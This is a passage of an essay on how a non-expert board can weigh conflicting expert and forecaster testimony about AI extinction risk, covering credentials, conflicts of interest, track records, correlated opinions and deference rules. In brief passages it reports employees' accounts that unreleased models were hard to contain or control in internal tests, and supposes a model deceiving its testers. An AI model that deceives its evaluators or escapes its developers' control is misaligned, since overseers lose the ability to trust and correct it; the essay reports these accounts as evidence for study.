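Anderson ranks people who testify about science on eight levels, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists trained in the relevant field in the middle, and leaders of that field who have won its major prizes at the top. The weight a layperson gives to testimony should rise most steeply over the top three levels, which cover active researchers. She applied her criteria to climate change, where the most active researchers are nearly all on one side. The ranking is much less helpful on AI risk, because Hinton and LeCun disagree and are both at the top.

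Goldman's account of credentials helps explain the difference. An institution certifies people when they have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that other machine learning researchers judged the candidate competent in it. No institution certifies people in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the field has no agreed methods to test candidates on.

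The ranking also undervalues forecasters. A superforecaster without a science degree would be on Anderson's lowest level, yet superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists on the questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that now have answers. Credentials are a better guide to reliability on narrower questions. A virologist's training is a good reason to listen to them on whether an AI system's instructions for making a pathogen would work, but not on whether governments will regulate such systems in time.

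Anderson also lists signs of dishonesty and irresponsibility, such as using misleading statistics, misrepresenting opponents, refusing to share data, and going to the press before making a case to other experts. The last of these would count against almost everyone in this debate, since AI companies publish many of their safety findings on their own websites and safety researchers often argue on blogs. A board that ignored such work would have to rely on journals, and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues took two years to appear in one. A more sensible test is whether the authors published enough detail for a critic to find their mistakes.

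Misrepresentation is easier to check. A staff member can find out in ten minutes that an advocate has shortened the 2023 survey's result to "a 5% chance of extinction". One such slip proves little, but an advocate who keeps using the shortened version after being corrected deserves less trust on matters the staff can't check.

Where experts have reached no consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk, because a board that is undecided about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20% has not concluded that it is zero.

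### Interests on every side

Goldman's evidence that interests matter is a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

If half of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavorable conclusion, then the company-sponsored reports, 95% of which avoided one, must have avoided one for at least 90% of the drugs that deserved it. Such a report is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, which makes it weak evidence that the drug is good. For a nonprofit's report, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 4.2. However, companies may have sponsored studies mainly of drugs they expected to do well, in which case these figures exaggerate the bias.

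A drug company's financial interest biases its claims in one direction, but the leader of an AI company has reasons to describe the product as both powerful and safe. Power attracts investors, customers and recruits, while safety reassures regulators and courts. Even a warning about extinction may help sales, since it implies that the product is very capable. Self-interest can therefore explain anything a chief executive says, so it doesn't help an outsider decide which statements to discount. A better test is whether the executive would have said the same thing if the facts were different. A company about to sell shares will call its next model powerful whether or not it is, but it is unlikely to announce that the model deceived its testers unless that happened.

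Campaigners and safety researchers also have interests, because their grants and jobs depend on other people's concern about AI. A safety researcher who came to believe that the danger was small might have to find a new career. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding. A novice will find this much harder to detect than one person's shareholding, because the colleagues who might expose it have the same interest. This is a good reason to discount a safety organization's opinion that its field is underfunded, but a weaker reason to discount a published experiment that other people can repeat. Some sceptics also have a stake, either in companies that would like less regulation or in research that competes for the same grants. Goldman's simplest rule, to trust whichever of two experts has no reason to mislead,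 will therefore seldom settle a dispute about AI.

An organization can instead estimate how much an interest weakens a particular statement. Let *a* be the chance that a candid speaker would make the statement if it were true, and *b* the chance that a candid speaker would make it if it were false. Let *q* be the chance that self-interest would lead this speaker to make it whatever the facts. Then:

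likelihood ratio = [q + (1 − q) × a] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × b]

Suppose a board gives a 10% chance to the claim that a company's newest model is hard to control, and an employee then says that it is. If the employee has no stake in saying so, and had a 60% chance of saying it if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the board's estimate rises to 40%. If there is a 20% chance that the employee would have said it whether or not it was true, the ratio falls to 2.4 and the estimate rises only to 21%. If that chance is 50%, the ratio is about 1.5 and the estimate rises only to 14%.

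The result is different when speakers have an interest in keeping quiet. If half of all employees would stay silent for fear of losing their jobs, whether or not the claim is true, the chance of hearing the statement is halved in both cases and the likelihood ratio is still 6. An organization therefore doesn't need to discount a statement for the speaker's interest in keeping quiet, which is the best argument for listening to staff who criticize their employers.

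### What people inside the companies add

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Because Coxon gave up the job, the warning is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch for Anthropic, but the resignation doesn't support every part of it equally. Coxon could see how Anthropic behaved, would have known much less about OpenAI, and had to judge the extinction risk largely from arguments that outsiders can also assess.

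The two companies had roughly 16,000 employees between them in July 2026, by Andrew Trask's count from LinkedIn. With that many employees, somebody is likely to resign in protest sooner or later even if both companies behave fairly well. One researcher's departure in alarm is therefore weak evidence on its own. Specific details, such as which safeguard the company skipped and when, would be much stronger evidence, especially if a second employee or a document confirmed them.

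According to the same newsletter, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger's work provides a basis for judging current models that few outsiders have, but this is also the conclusion Anthropic would most like people to believe. The estimate for the next decade is less convenient for the company, unless one accepts the charge of fear marketing. But inside knowledge helps less with that estimate, because it depends on systems that nobody has built yet and on how governments and competitors will respond to them. A board should therefore not treat the 10% as the result of an internal test.

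In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It also said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The claim about power makes the companies look good, and employees who own shares might gain from it. The claim about control is harder to attribute to self-interest, because a company earns little from a product it can't release. The companies' replies also fit the employees' account reasonably well. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

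An outsider could not have learned these things from published papers, so the report is valuable. But "many" employees could be 50 or 5,000, and the worried ones may have been more eager to talk to a journalist. The insiders also drew different conclusions, since some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Inside information seems most useful for questions about what the newest models can do and how the companies handle them. An insurer that covers AI accidents over the next two years should take such reports very seriously, but they add much less to an estimate for 2100.

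### Who forecast AI progress well

Goldman uses the example of an eclipse to show how a novice can check an expert's record. Hardly anyone living in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but people in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it happens. AI forecasts can work the same way. A trustee who could never have predicted when a machine would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can easily find out that two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

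The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions participants answered in the 2022 tournament now have known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
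|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four outcomes resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. If a board counts them as one piece of evidence, they favor the specialists' picture of AI progress by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

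The specialists may also owe some of this success to a general optimism about technology. Climate specialists expected carbon capture machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were closer to the outcome for AI but further from it for carbon capture. Across all the questions settled so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but as individuals neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

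People who were already worried about AI forecast its progress in 2025 rather well. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for that year from 421 people, most of whom had heard of the exercise through a newsletter or social media. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research. But they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points, and they expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

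Epoch AI also checked the ranges that some participants gave, which were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for the technical tests contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Each percentage comes from many people's answers to one question, so a single surprising outcome can distort it, and it can't show how well calibrated the participants are in general.

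AI progress was then faster than most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. On the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected. By September, the best score was 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

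Todd argued in 2025 that machines might match humans in general by 2030, so he has some stake in showing that progress was fast, and he chose which forecasts to count. But the basic result is hard to dispute, because the outcomes are public and he includes his own failures. He also gives readers a way to adjust for company leaders' optimism, since those who had taken a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

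Choosing other predictions could lead to a much harsher verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks the public predictions it describes as the loudest. It counts four of the five settled ones as misses, including predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and one by Hinton about the end of radiologists' work. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, and the site counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a complete miss, so the two verdicts conflict less than they appear to. Still, the ledger is a reminder that a great scientist can be a poor forecaster.

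The method of grading also matters when forecasters grade themselves. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses humans within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. The scenario was too fast by either method, but Todd still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts because most others were much too slow.

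A good record in one year doesn't guarantee a good one the next. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third among the 421 people in Epoch AI's review. In January 2026 she predicted that by December the best AI systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best measured figure was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. By March, she writes, her forecast already felt "much too conservative".

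Short track records can also mislead because they may reflect luck. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and could see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. When the scientists also adjusted their opinions toward those of colleagues with the best records, the community became less accurate than when everyone relied on their own tosses. Some scientists had good records early on through luck, others copied them, and soon opinions were so similar that the records could no longer show who was best. Waiting for 50 tosses before listening to anyone largely solved the problem.

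AI forecasting has a short track record. A few people became prominent by correctly predicting that large language models would improve quickly, but this was close to one big prediction. An organization that follows them should check whether they have also been right on other questions, and whether newer forecasters reached their views independently or adopted them from the prominent ones.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

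A foundation worried about extinction can use these records only if people who forecast AI progress well also judge its dangers well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by comparing participants' accuracy on questions that had been settled with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

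Forecasting skill may still matter for judging risk. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and 38 questions are too few to measure a person's skill well. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and the scores correlated with skill at 0.5, we would expect the scores and risk estimates to correlate at only 0.15. That is about as large as the margin of error with 169 participants, so the tournament could have missed it. For now, though, nobody can use the tournament's scores to argue that either the worried or the unworried participants are more credible about catastrophe.

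Epoch AI found something similar over a shorter period. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 scores on AI research tests than those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People who expect similar test scores can still disagree about how much those tests matter.

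The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI progress justify raising their risk estimates somewhat. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to 1%. An organization that now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain should use a figure close to 1%, which is still only a sixth of the specialists' figure on the same assumption. The remaining disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, which no test of mathematics or programming can settle.

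Joseph Carlsmith's chain of probabilities leads to a similar conclusion. If his first step, that people will be able to build affordable systems that plan and act strategically, were certain instead of 65% likely, his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 8%. Perfect forecasting of capabilities would therefore raise the estimate by about half, while doubt about whether such systems would seek power could change it many times over.

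Some forecasting questions that have already been settled bear more directly on danger. Participants in Epoch AI's review gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. So these mostly worried forecasters underestimated one danger and overestimated how much the public would react. Both errors suggest that the situation was worse than they thought, but two outcomes are far too few to support a general conclusion about their judgment.

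AI forecasters may eventually provide better evidence. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers can test them on far more questions than any person would answer, to measure how quickly accuracy declines as the questions become less ordinary. Alexander notes that this work still has to be done. Until then, an organization should give extra weight to good forecasters of AI progress on when powerful systems will arrive, but little or no extra weight on whether those systems will cause a catastrophe.

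### Is the attempt hopeless?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use Goldman's and Anderson's criteria as intended. To judge whether a rebuttal is any good, whether funding has corrupted a field or whether a past success is relevant, a novice would need the expertise that the criteria are supposed to replace. For example, a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Philosophers criticize experts for "epistemic trespassing", or passing judgment on fields outside their own. Levy thinks a novice who chooses between experts is doing the same thing with even less preparation.

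Levy says that people on the wrong side of a dispute also check experts' credentials and funding. They go wrong because they rely on unreliable institutions to tell them whose credentials are good and whose funding is suspect. People can use these checks to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but not to establish that their original trust was sound. Levy's advice is to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful.

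Much of Levy's argument is right, and the AI debate supports it. Each side accuses the other of having a financial motive, and both include eminent scientists. But Levy asks whether the criteria can justify a novice in siding with one expert against another, which is a higher standard than a board has to meet. A board that works with probabilities doesn't need to pick a side, and can make good use of evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 or 2. Levy himself accepts that the criteria are appropriate signs of reliability and that reminders to apply them sometimes help.

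Levy's case against track records is also weaker for AI risk than for the disputes he has in mind. He argues that simple, public records can't help with a lasting controversy, because "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That may be true of climate change, but the evidence on AI forecasters is new. Nobody could have scored the tournament's forecasts when participants made them in 2022, and the next large group of questions won't have answers until 2030. Sceptics of AI risk and worried researchers also largely agree on whether a system won a medal or reached a given score, whereas climate sceptics dispute the temperature record. Levy's pessimism is fully justified on extinction, because there is no track record to consult.

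Levy would rather improve the signals that reach the public than train novices to judge experts. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped strangers do business once they could no longer rely on personal reputation. Public scoring of forecasts is a modest example of what he wants, and an organization can add to it by asking its advisers to write down a few short-term predictions. The organization still has to trust whoever scores the forecasts. For example, Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and so had an interest in how fast progress appeared to be. But a sceptical trustee can look up the test scores and revenue figures, whereas there is no comparable way to check an estimate of the chance of extinction.

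## How much agreement counts when experts share sources

A board that can't judge the arguments about AI risk can still count the people who accept them. Goldman lists the agreement of additional experts as a source of evidence, and it looks like the easiest one to use. A hundred experts who agree may be much better evidence than one, or hardly better, depending on how they came to agree.

### When numbers help

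The best argument for counting heads is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

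Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

The theorem looks much less believable when a board applies it to a real split. If each expert is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true, each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the opinions are also independent, their ratios multiply and opposing opinions cancel. When 60 experts endorse a claim and 40 reject it, the 20 extra endorsements therefore have a combined ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A board that had given the claim a 10% chance would have to raise its estimate to 99.7%. Hardly any boards would do so after a 60 to 40 split among AI researchers, and they would be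 right not to, because they can't safely assume either the experts' accuracy or their independence.

Experts' ability to predict extinction is doubtful because no one has a track record of doing it. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority view among 101 independent experts is right about 2% of the time, so consulting more experts makes the majority view less reliable.

People's opinions can fail to be independent even when nobody influences anybody else. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they may still have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts and methods. These common causes make them more likely to be right or wrong together.

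In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) show that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror hears about the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading.

If shared evidence would mislead even an ideal reader 20% of the time, whichever answer is true, then a conclusion shared by a million competent readers will be right only 80% of the time. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so a board that gave their conclusion a 10% chance would raise its estimate to at most 31%. AI experts assessing extinction risk are in a similar position, since they mostly discuss the same published experiments and new models and a fairly small set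 of arguments. More readers make it less likely that everyone has misread this material, but only new evidence can show that the material is misleading.

### The effective number of independent opinions

Estimates raise the same problem as votes. Averaging several people's estimates helps because their errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction don't cancel. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For n equally accurate experts, with the same correlation between every pair:

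effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters around the truth. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. The effective number of experts therefore can't exceed 1/ρ, however many there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same formula for experts who state probabilities.

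| Correlation (ρ) | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Suppose a hundred experts all endorse a claim, and each endorsement alone would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the endorsements were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰⁰, a number with 18 digits. In Kahn's model, with a correlation of 0.3, the combined ratio is only about 1.5 to the power of 3.3, or a little under 4. The board's estimate would then rise from 10% to about 29%, compared with 14% after hearing one expert.

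A board can't work out ρ from how often experts agree, because reliable experts often agree just by being right, even if they have nothing else in common. Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six on yes-or-no questions must agree at least two thirds of the time. The board needs to know whether the experts would also agree when they are wrong.

The formula also does not account for the communities that real experts belong to. Suppose 100 experts form two communities of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each community and none between them. Each community counts as 3.2 independent experts, for a total of 6.4, about twice as many as a single community of 100. Adding one independent outsider to a single community of 99 raises the effective number of experts by 1, compared with less than 0.001 for adding another member.

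### Followers and the people they follow

Goldman reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a novice learns from the followers of a guru. If they believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. He proves this by splitting the likelihood ratio of two people's agreement into two factors:

combined ratio = leader's ratio × (chance that the follower agrees if the leader is right ÷ chance that the follower agrees if the leader is wrong)

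A blind follower is certain to agree whether the leader is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1. The factor is also 1 for someone who adopts 80% of the leader's true opinions and 80% of the false ones. But if a colleague would accept 90% of the leader's true claims and only 45% of the false ones, the factor is 2, and the colleague's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Goldman says this can happen when the colleague has separate evidence, such as another experiment, or has looked for flaws in the leader's reasoning and found none that held up.

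Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not always true and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers must choose whom to follow, and choosing well takes some competence. Suppose two leading researchers disagree, and each of 100 junior colleagues adopts one leader's opinion without examining it. If each has a 55% chance of picking the leader who is right, and they choose independently, a 60-to-40 split favors the majority's leader by a likelihood ratio of (0.55 ÷ 0.45)²⁰, or about 55. If each instead adopts the opinion of whichever leader supervised their doctorate, the ratio is 1, and the split is not evidence for either leader.

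Goldman's formula can accommodate these skilled choosers, because they are more likely to side with a leader who is right. His conclusion still holds for followers who would have been just as loyal if the leader had been wrong. The important practical question is how people choose their leaders. If most of them rely on the same reputation, their choices aren't independent either. Coady offers only a qualified defense of going by the numbers.

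Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, Barnett recounts, by rejecting the widely held principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing, at least among people who are equally rational and well informed. She argued that people who rely on a source responsibly assess its reliability and watch for reasons to doubt it, so their agreement carries some weight. In her view, people who merely parrot a source are not a counterexample, because they are not as rational as the source.

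Barnett illustrates the dispute with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answers. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies blindly, an answer they share has an 83% chance of being right, the same as Beth's answer alone. If he has a 50% chance of catching any mistake she makes and never changes a correct answer, the chance rises to 91%. If he had worked separately and were as good as Beth, it would be 96% on a yes-or-no question. Lackey is right that agreement adds some evidence when the copying is responsible, but in this example it adds less than if Chad had worked separately.

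However, people's opinions can be dependent even if nobody copies anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while one person, Dawn, uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Because the millions use the same method, they are all wrong about the same chickens, even though they are perfectly rational and may never have met. So if Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider either sex equally likely.

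Barnett therefore suggests asking whether someone who knew one expert's opinion could have predicted the other's. If they could have predicted it with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing. The same test applies to a follower who checks only the leader's general reliability. A favorable check is evidence, but a board that already knows about it learns nothing more when the follower repeats the leader's opinion. The board should therefore ask a well-informed follower why they trust that leader.

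### How a list can grow without new evidence

People can also stop adding evidence when they respond sensibly to each other. Economists call this an informational cascade. Suppose the organizers of an open letter approach researchers one at a time and show each of them who has signed and who has declined. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the right answer two thirds of the time. They sign if the warning seems more likely true than false, and follow their own evidence if the two seem equally likely.

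- Ana's evidence supports the warning, so she signs.
- Ben's evidence supports it too, so he signs.
- Carla's evidence is against it. But she can tell that Ana and Ben both had evidence in favor, which makes it two to one, so she signs.
- Dev realizes that Carla would have signed whatever her evidence was, so her name tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he signs.

Everyone after Dev signs for the same reason. A list of 100 names then contains only Ana's and Ben's private evidence, with a combined likelihood ratio of 2 × 2, or 4. If both were misled, all 100 signers are wrong.

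With evidence of this quality, a group ends up in a mistaken cascade one time in five. The blog post *An Information Cascade* (2010) gives the same figure for students who take turns guessing which color of marble is more common. It adds that the chance of error would shrink toward zero if the students could see the marbles that others had drawn, not just their guesses. In the letter example, the majority of 101 researchers' private evidence would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

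Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, argue that cascades are better understood as a form of cooperation. Carla improves her own chance of being right by considering the earlier names, but outsiders who count her signature as a separate opinion are worse off.

Most open letters are even harder to interpret because they don't list the people who declined to sign. A private survey prevents this kind of cascade because respondents can't see how others are answering, though respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers almost certainly knew what the field's most famous members had said that year.

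Committees can lose information in a similar way. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) discusses the expert commissions that advise the Norwegian and Swedish governments and often report a consensus. Readers give more weight to a consensus, so members are under pressure to go along with it. A foundation that convenes an advisory panel can easily reduce this pressure by collecting each member's estimate in writing before the panel meets.

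### Shared sources on both sides of the AI debate

People who are very worried about AI tend to know each other. Many safety researchers entered the field through the same few fellowships and took advice from the same senior figures. They debate on the same online forums, work for a small number of companies and non-profits, and often depend on the same funders. Many of their estimates also rely on the argument from instrumental convergence, so a flaw in that argument would affect hundreds of estimates.

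The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* rely somewhat less on shared sources than this suggests, because staff at competing companies have seen different unreleased models. But these companies can still share an intellectual culture, especially when people move between them.

Less worried experts also share influences. Machine learning researchers take similar courses, publish at the same conferences, and build careers on measurable results, which may make them dismiss dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate. Superforecasters learn to start with how often something has happened before, and those in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also discussed their forecasts in teams. If history is a poor guide to a technology without precedent, most of them will be wrong together.

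Nobody can measure ρ for extinction, because that would take many forecasts with known outcomes. But on AI progress, forecasters have erred in the same direction. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI on all three language tests and at the mathematics Olympiad, and the mostly worried people in Epoch AI's review underestimated AI companies' revenue. Most of a group may err together again, so assuming a correlation close to zero within either side of the debate would be optimistic.

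If the correlation within each group is 0.3, the tournament's 88 superforecasters count as about 3.2 independent experts, and so do the 59 people who answered the Summit on Existential Security's survey. The larger number of superforecasters is then no reason to prefer their estimate.

Shared sources make agreement among experts weaker evidence, but they don't make the shared opinion less likely to be true than if only one of the experts had voiced it. The experts who worry about AI risk could all have learned from one person who was right. Calling the other side a herd, as each side sometimes does, therefore doesn't refute its position. A board that discounts a group for thinking alike should still count it as at least one expert, and should apply the same discount to the group it prefers.

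### Agreement from different directions

Wright explains the value of varied experts using an idea from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought a theory deserved more confidence when different kinds of facts supported it. Ten identical experts who decide separately are in effect checking the same evidence ten times. Experts with different skills can notice different mistakes, so they are less likely to all accept a false claim.

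This doesn't mean that experts should avoid each other. Another philosopher, Finnur Dellsén, offered a proof that agreement is more reliable when it comes from more independent experts. Wright shows that the proof assumes independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so the assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. But some of it could come from colleagues helping each other see the truth. An economist and an engineer who talk may rule out an error that neither could have ruled out alone. The danger is that one of them will give way without being convinced.

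A board should pay particular attention when groups that usually disagree about AI reach the same conclusion. On the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, both the experts and the superforecasters thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event was more likely than not by the end of 2050. Few people would have predicted this, because superforecasters had been far less worried than specialists about extinction. By Barnett's test, their agreement is therefore more informative than the same agreement between two groups of safety researchers. Their judgments are still not fully independent, because both groups follow the same news about AI.

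Agreement across camps is evidence only for the claim they agree on. Nate Soares and Steven Pinker disagree about the risk of extinction, but both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Their signatures are evidence about a company's conduct, not about that risk.

Agreement also counts for less when experts reject each other's reasons. Suppose a third of experts expect a catastrophe because AI systems will escape control, and think the danger of terrorists using AI is exaggerated. Another third believe the reverse, and the rest dismiss both dangers. Two thirds of the experts expect a catastrophe, yet two thirds also reject each argument for it. A board would be alarmed if it trusted the majority on the conclusion, but not if it trusted the majority on each argument. The agreement would count for much more if the two worried groups found each other's arguments plausible.

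### Estimating dependence

An organization can learn a good deal about dependence by putting a few questions to the experts who agree, or to the person presenting them:

- Did you reach this view before you knew what the others thought, and did you write it down at the time?
- Which experiment or argument matters most to your estimate, and how far would the estimate move if it turned out to be wrong?
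- Who trained you, who employs you and who pays for your work?
- On which important question do you disagree with most of your colleagues?
- Which of your forecasts have failed, and did your colleagues make the same mistake?

If eight of ten advisers name the same argument as decisive and say they would halve their estimates without it, the board should count them as close to one adviser on that point. If they name different experiments, and some of them held the opposite view until recently, the board should count them as several. The answers give only a rough value for ρ, but that is enough. If ρ is between 0.2 and 0.5, a hundred experts are worth between two and five independent ones, and the first ten provide at least about three quarters of that. An organization that has already heard ten people from one community should spend its remaining time on someone who learned about AI elsewhere.

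## How far a non-expert should defer

A board that has chosen which experts to hear still has to decide how far to move toward their opinions. Suppose the foundation's trustees have two advisers. Ruth, who builds AI systems, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. Omar, who studies whether such systems would escape human control, puts it at 30%. The trustees think both are competent but can't follow either one's technical reasoning. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deferring to experts, and most of them work much better with one expert than with two.

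### Copying the expert's number

The simplest rule is to believe whatever the expert believes. With H for the claim and a vertical bar for "given that", the rule is:

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) gives the example of a local weather forecaster. Given that her probability of rain is 60%, Elga's is also 60%.

If the board has heard only from Ruth, this rule sets the board's credence at 2%. Once the board has also heard from Omar, the rule gives 2% when applied to Ruth and 30% when applied to Omar, and the board can't hold both.

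The rule covers only one expert at a time, so it doesn't tell the board what to believe given both answers. Even if both experts were perfect, their estimates alone wouldn't be enough to answer that question. Suppose Ruth and Omar began with the same estimate, then studied independent sets of evidence and interpreted them flawlessly. If both began at 10%, their combined evidence supports about 7%. If both began at 1%, each has found reasons to worry more, and their combined evidence supports about 46%, higher than either of their estimates. Trustees who hear only "2%" and "30%" can't tell which of these situations they are in.

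Few people deserve full deference, even when nobody contradicts them. Elga would believe a weather forecaster who predicted snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted that it would rain eggplants. He adds that people should never be certain of their ability to identify good advisers, so even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust.

### Information and judgment

According to Elga, someone who defers completely to an expert relies on both the expert's information and the expert's judgment, meaning how well the expert forms opinions from that information. An expert can have one without the other. A drunk forecaster may misread complete data, and a sober forecaster who reads the data perfectly may not know that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) likewise traces everyone's imperfect beliefs to incomplete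 evidence and imperfect responses to it.

For an expert with good judgment who lacks some information, Elga amends the rule. If P′ stands for the expert's credences and X for whatever the layperson knows and the expert doesn't, then:

P(H | the expert's credences are P′) = P′(H | X)

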